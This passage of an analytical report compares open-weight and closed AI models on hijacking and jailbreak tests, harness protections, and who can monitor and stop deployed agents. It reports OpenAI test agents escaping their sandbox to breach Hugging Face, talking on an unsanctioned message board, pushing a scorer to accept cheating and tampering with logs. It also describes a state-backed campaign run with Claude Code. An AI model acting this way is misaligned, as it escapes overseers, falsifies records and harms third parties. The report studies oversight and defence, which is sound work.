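CAISI's earlier results for DeepSeek were much worse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. GLM-5.2's result under public attacks suggests that not all open-weight models shared this weakness.

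TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested local copies of the weights instead of using vendors' services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, the one open-weight US model in the comparison. NIST doesn't say in its announcement whether the closed models had their filters on. It also gives one combined figure for the US models, so readers can't compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone. That comparison would have been a fairer test of the models' training.

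*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before Moonshot had released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of "Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. K3 may therefore have run behind software that people who later downloaded the weights didn't have.

The closed models again had their system-level safeguards off. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. On the simulated corporate network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps and the leading US models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, but UK AISI and CAISI didn't report any hijacking tests or say how often the closed services would have intervened with their filters on. The evaluation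 therefore compares capability and provides only limited evidence about K3's safeguards.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24.4% in the later evaluation. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for its figure, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone. Neither evaluation explains it.

| Evaluation | Access to the open-weight model | Vendor filters on closed models |
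|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Local copies, according to TechRepublic | Not stated in NIST's announcement |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | CAISI's own servers | Off for capability, on for safety |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Before the weights' release, host not described | Off |

CAISI did not use hosting companies to test GLM-5.2 and warns that their services could produce different results, especially on security and safeguards. Other researchers accept that risk. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran AgentDojo on 13 models, all through OpenRouter.

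### Whether to compare a filtered service with bare weights

A company choosing between Claude and a self-hosted GLM needs to know how each will behave when its employees use it. Claude comes with Anthropic's filters and GLM doesn't. Turning the filters off for the comparison would hide a protection the company would have. An outside attacker also has to get past the whole service, which is the best argument for CAISI's choice to run its safety tests on public configurations.

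But readers could easily mistake the result for a finding about the models' training. If a filter accounts for most of Claude's lead, the company could narrow the gap by putting its own filter around GLM, much as AgentDojo's tool filter protected GPT-4o. A company that rents GLM may also get filters from the hosting provider. The closed service's score may also go out of date when the vendor changes its filters.

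Self-hosters can remove safeguards, which complicates both arguments. They can switch off any filter, or edit the weights so that the model stops refusing (abliteration). CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because they cover only misuse through prompts. A vendor can block a customer who misuses its service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that open models' growing cyber skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

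An operator's ability to remove safeguards matters much less for hijacking than for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a reason to remove them, but an operator whose agent reads untrusted email would be the victim of a hijacking and has every reason to keep them. Adding a sensible filter to GLM-5.2 would therefore make a hijacking test more realistic for a careful business, but in a misuse test it would make the model look safer than it is, because a criminal would remove the filter.

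Evaluators can reasonably compare a filtered service with bare weights as long as they present the result as a comparison of two deployments. The comparison provides little evidence about which developer trained its model better.

### Configurations that would make the comparison fair

The right configuration depends on the question:

| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did its developer train to be safer? | Vendor filters off | No added filters, trained refusals intact |
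| Which is safer for a business to deploy? | Public service | The filters and harness that the business would run |
| How much could each help a determined attacker? | Public service, with adaptive jailbreaks | Refusals removed, tool calls working properly |

CAISI's published tests of GLM-5.2 don't fully cover the last of these, because CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed. Running the closed models with and without their filters would show how much the filters contribute in the hijacking comparison. Most outside researchers can't do that, since only the vendor can turn its filters off. They can at least report that the filters were on, and test the open-weight model with and without a filter of their own.

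Evaluators should also check that tool calls work before they run the harmful tasks. For an open-weight model, that means reproducing a published score on a test that uses tools, as well as on science or mathematics questions. They should report the share of calls that the parser lost, the number of retries and the score on harmless versions of the tasks. For hijacking tests, they should report the number of attempts and whether anyone adapted the attacks to the model.

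Finally, they should split the harm score by outcome. The illustrative counts below come from two copies of the same weights on 100 harmful tasks, one with a working parser and one with a faulty parser:

| Outcome | Working parser | Faulty parser |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 50 |
| Tried, but the parser lost a call | 0 | 30 |
| Tried and failed for another reason | 10 | 10 |
| Completed the harmful task | 40 | 10 |

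Publishing only the last row would make the second copy look four times as safe as the first. The full table shows that both copies refused equally often, and that fixing the parser would eliminate 30 of the second copy's apparent safety successes.

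## Who can watch and stop a deployed agent

Safety tests end before an agent is deployed. After that, somebody has to notice when it causes harm, work out what happened and stop it. People who favour closed models argue that a vendor is well placed to do this because every request passes through its servers. The vendor can log and filter traffic, ban a customer's account and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people run.

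People who favour open-weight models reply that a vendor's logs are little use to anyone the vendor doesn't share them with. A hospital that runs its own agent can record every token the model reads or writes and every tool call. It doesn't have to send patient records to another company, or trust that company to report its own mistakes. But nobody can see all the copies of a published model, or recall them.

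Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different operators. The hospital wants to keep its own agent under control. If a criminal self-hosts an agent, the person best able to observe it is the one misusing it.

### What each party can see and stop

In the table, the operator is the business or person that deploys the agent, and the user is whoever gives it tasks.

| Party | Closed service | Rented open-weight model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
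|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Sees requests, outputs and hidden reasoning. Can block a request, an account or the whole model | Sees nothing unless it is also the host. Can't stop other hosts' copies | Sees nothing and can't recall the copy |
| Hosting provider | Usually the vendor | Sees requests and outputs. Can cut off its own customers | None |
| Operator | Sees the calls its own harness runs. Can stop its agent and cancel its passwords and keys | The same, plus any reasoning the host returns. Can move to another host | Sees every token and call. Can shut down the server |
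| User | Sees what the interface shows. Can stop a run if there is a control for it | The same | The same, unless the user is also the operator |
| Outside investigator | Depends on the vendor, the operator and any victims for records | Depends on the host, the operator and any victims, but can test the published weights | Depends on the operator and any victims, but can test the published weights |

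A company that hosts open-weight models can see much of what a customer's agent does, but a customer who loses access can move the same work to another host that serves the same weights. Each host also decides what to log and how long to keep it.

The systems an agent acts on keep records too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the vendor of a hosted agent holds the record of the agent's run, while the customer holds the logs of its own cloud accounts, databases and login system. So a customer can check much of what an agent did without the vendor's help. The customer's logs are also harder for an agent to falsify if it has no access to them.

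### Anthropic and the GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example of vendor oversight dates from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

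Each target could see only the activity on its own systems, while Anthropic could see requests aimed at many targets and connect them to the same group. If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no vendor would have had logs to search or an account to ban.

The case is weaker evidence that vendors catch most misuse. Anthropic noticed the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar campaigns it missed. The public account also comes from Anthropic, which benefits if customers and governments believe its monitoring works. And a banned group could switch to an open-weight model without losing much capability, because the best ones are only months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks.

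### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that was running with reduced safeguards. The incident is a test of whether a vendor can control agents when it owns the model, the harness and all the logs. It is weak evidence about how OpenAI monitors its customers, because no customer was using these agents.

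OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier incidents. Agents used an internal software store to communicate with one another in May, and they compromised the same store in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company had the records it needed but still didn't prevent the breach.

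Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July and OpenAI came forward five days later. If the agents had run on a self-hosted model, Hugging Face would have had the same records and would have had to wait for the operator to come forward.

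Outside reviewers then relied on OpenAI for access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report working at the company's offices for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. The agents spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheating, and some of their efforts involved tampering with logs.

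OpenAI also influenced what the reviewers covered by defining the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The reviewers' own dates begin on 26 June, which still leaves out the activity in May. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticises OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if companies won't agree to it.

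METR also wants deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that the investigations could take weeks or months.

Published weights would let investigators rerun the model without anyone's permission. They would still need the operator's logs to find out what happened in the original incident. To find out why the model behaved that way, they would also need the developer's training records, which open-weight developers rarely publish.

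### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the public can learn about widely used agents. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that can act with little supervision, are available to the public, and have many users or a prominent developer. Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, without testing the agents, and a second annotator checked every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the results, but only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

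The AI Agent Index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only observe. According to its website, 13 agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An evaluation of the underlying model doesn't count, because tools and permissions can change what the agent does. Of all 30 agents in the index, 25 have no disclosed internal safety results and 23 have no public information on testing by outsiders.

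Many operators and users also get an incomplete view. Ten agents show their reasoning and detailed records of their actions, and another six show a summary of their reasoning without detailed tool records. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four autonomous agents do not. Some business platforms offer no way to stop one agent without stopping them all.

People dealing with an agent often can't tell that it is one. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent identifies itself as AI by default. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from. Websites that these agents visit would often have the same difficulty that Hugging Face had in identifying its attacker, though an attacker running its own agent would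 presumably switch off any signature.

Staufer and colleagues class 23 of the agents as fully closed and seven as having an open framework or harness. They don't compare the two groups directly, but their lists allow a rough comparison. Two of the seven open-harness agents (Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n) and two of the 23 closed agents (HubSpot Breeze and IBM watsonx) have no documented stop control. These numbers are too small to establish a difference. A missing description also matters less when the operator can read the code and end the program.

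An agent can have an open harness and still run a closed model. Codex does this by default with OpenAI's models, and almost all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The index is therefore good evidence that agent developers disclose little about safety, but it can't show whether open-weight agents are easier or harder to oversee. It also describes agents only as they were on 31 December 2025.

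### Whether a harness's protections work

An operator can control an agent through its harness, whichever model the agent uses. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rated 40 coding harnesses on ten kinds of protection, such as network restrictions and audit logs. It confirmed that the protection existed in 205 of the 400 cases and was absent in 83, and reached no conclusion in the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed protections, 109 were off by default.

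The open harnesses were easier to assess. Zhu and colleagues couldn't settle 53.1% of the ratings for closed harnesses, compared with 15.9% for open ones. They couldn't establish whether any of the 13 closed products filters hijacking attempts out of the text an agent reads. The closed products may have good protections, but a customer can't confirm that from public material.

Zhu and colleagues then tested six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Every harness ran the open-weight GLM-5.2, so differences between models couldn't affect the results. The 23 coding tasks contained misleading or malicious material, but an agent could complete the requested work without following it. Separate checks measured how much of the work the agent completed and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred. Where possible, they ran each task ten times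 with a setting off and ten times with it on.

| Setting | Attack effects that occurred, off → on | Work completed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of actions | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
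| Limits on which files the agent can use | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for outside tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Automatic approval is the only setting that removes a protection. It let agents finish more work, but also let nearly all the attacks through. Network isolation stopped almost every attack it was tested against, but some legitimate tasks also needed the network. The 20-point drop in completed work in untrusted projects came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start.

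Results differed widely between products, which the averages don't show. Limiting file access cut the attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. Some attacks got past a restriction because the agent could reach the same result by another permitted route. An operator who only checks that a protection is switched on could therefore have much less control than expected.

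The approval results may not apply to human supervisors, because when automatic approval was off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the agent's requests using fixed criteria. A person who has to approve dozens of actions an hour may pay less attention. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes an August 2026 warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that frequent requests can lead people to approve actions by reflex.

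Zhu and colleagues left closed harnesses out of these tests because they are harder to test reproducibly. Many run inside a graphical code editor, and an automated test may not reproduce what happens when a person uses one. The six harnesses they chose were among those with the most confirmed protections, so the results may be better than a typical open harness would get.

Researchers apply the label "open" differently. Zhu and colleagues count Claude Code as open because they could inspect an unofficial copy of its source code, while Staufer and colleagues list it as closed. Most of the audit logs they confirmed were on by default, but the benchmark didn't test them, so it provides no evidence on whether an operator could use the logs to reconstruct an attack.

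### What the rules ask of each side

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which began in February 2026, supports industry standards, open protocols and research into agent security and identity. Its guidelines are voluntary and cover all agents, without separate rules for open-weight models. When an agent uses an employee's login, the records appear to show the employee acting, and NIST's work on identity could make agents easier to trace. NIST's August warning also covered agents that run on a person's own computer with that person's permissions. An organisation can't easily track these agents from a central register.

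In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten principles for such systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and temporary access that the operator can revoke. It should also be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. A business can apply them to Claude or to a self-hosted GLM, but nothing forces a criminal to do so.

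NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Under an executive order, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence". The voluntary practices include limiting an agent's access, watching for unexpected activity and building ways to stop it quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the evidence to keep after an incident, including model weights, reasoning and tool calls, even those the system rejected. Companies should also notify affected parties and share information with the government.

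The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The Hugging Face breach appears to fit. GTG-1002 doesn't, because people directed that campaign, and neither does agent hijacking, because an attacker gives the instructions. A register built on this definition would miss much of the misuse that supporters of closed models worry about most.

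The EU AI Act, which is binding law, partly exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. They are exempt from these two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

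The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. That would put the model below the threshold, although the European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

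Operators also have duties. Once the Act's rules for high-risk uses apply, a hospital that uses an agent for such a purpose will have to keep logs and assign people to oversee it, whether the model is open or closed. But the developer of an open-weight model would have to learn about incidents from operators, victims or the news, even if the law requires it to report them.

### The incident data that would settle the dispute

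The number of known incidents can't show which side oversees agents better, because a company that monitors closely may report more incidents than one that doesn't, and criminals running self-hosted agents don't report theirs. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, and estimates the true total at more than 80. All of them involve the companies' own training and testing.

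Suppose, for illustration, that attackers run 100 campaigns on closed services and 100 on self-hosted models. Vendors detect and publish 40 of the first group, while victims manage to identify the model in four of the second:

```
published incidents, closed services:     40 of 100
published incidents, self-hosted models:   4 of 100
```

Closed services would appear in ten times as many reports despite equal misuse. To avoid this bias, researchers could start with a random sample of intrusions that security companies have investigated and try to establish which model, if any, the attackers used. Hugging Face's experience suggests that they would often fail, so they should also publish the share of cases they could not resolve.

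Each record should also include who first noticed the problem and when the harmful activity began, was detected and stopped. Current reports mix these measures. A contributed TechRadar article cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. These figures can't be compared because the first measures time to detection and the second measures time to notification. Researchers would also need to know how much work agents do in each kind of deployment to turn the counts into rates.

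For deliberate misuse, the value of a vendor's power to ban groups depends mostly on what they do next. Bans prevent little harm if groups that lose access to Claude usually resume the same work on an open-weight model within days, but a lot if most give up or become much less effective. To find out, vendors could share the signs they use to recognise these groups with trusted investigators, who could then look for the same groups in later attacks.

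Honest operators are easier to study by experiment. With the consent of vendors, hosts and businesses, evaluators could run harmless agents that overstep agreed limits, without telling the monitoring staff when. They would record how long each organisation's staff took to notice and stop the agent, and how many ordinary runs the staff interrupted by mistake. Direct access to every token would be a real advantage for businesses that host their own models if they did as well as the closed vendors, but not if they usually failed to look at the logs.
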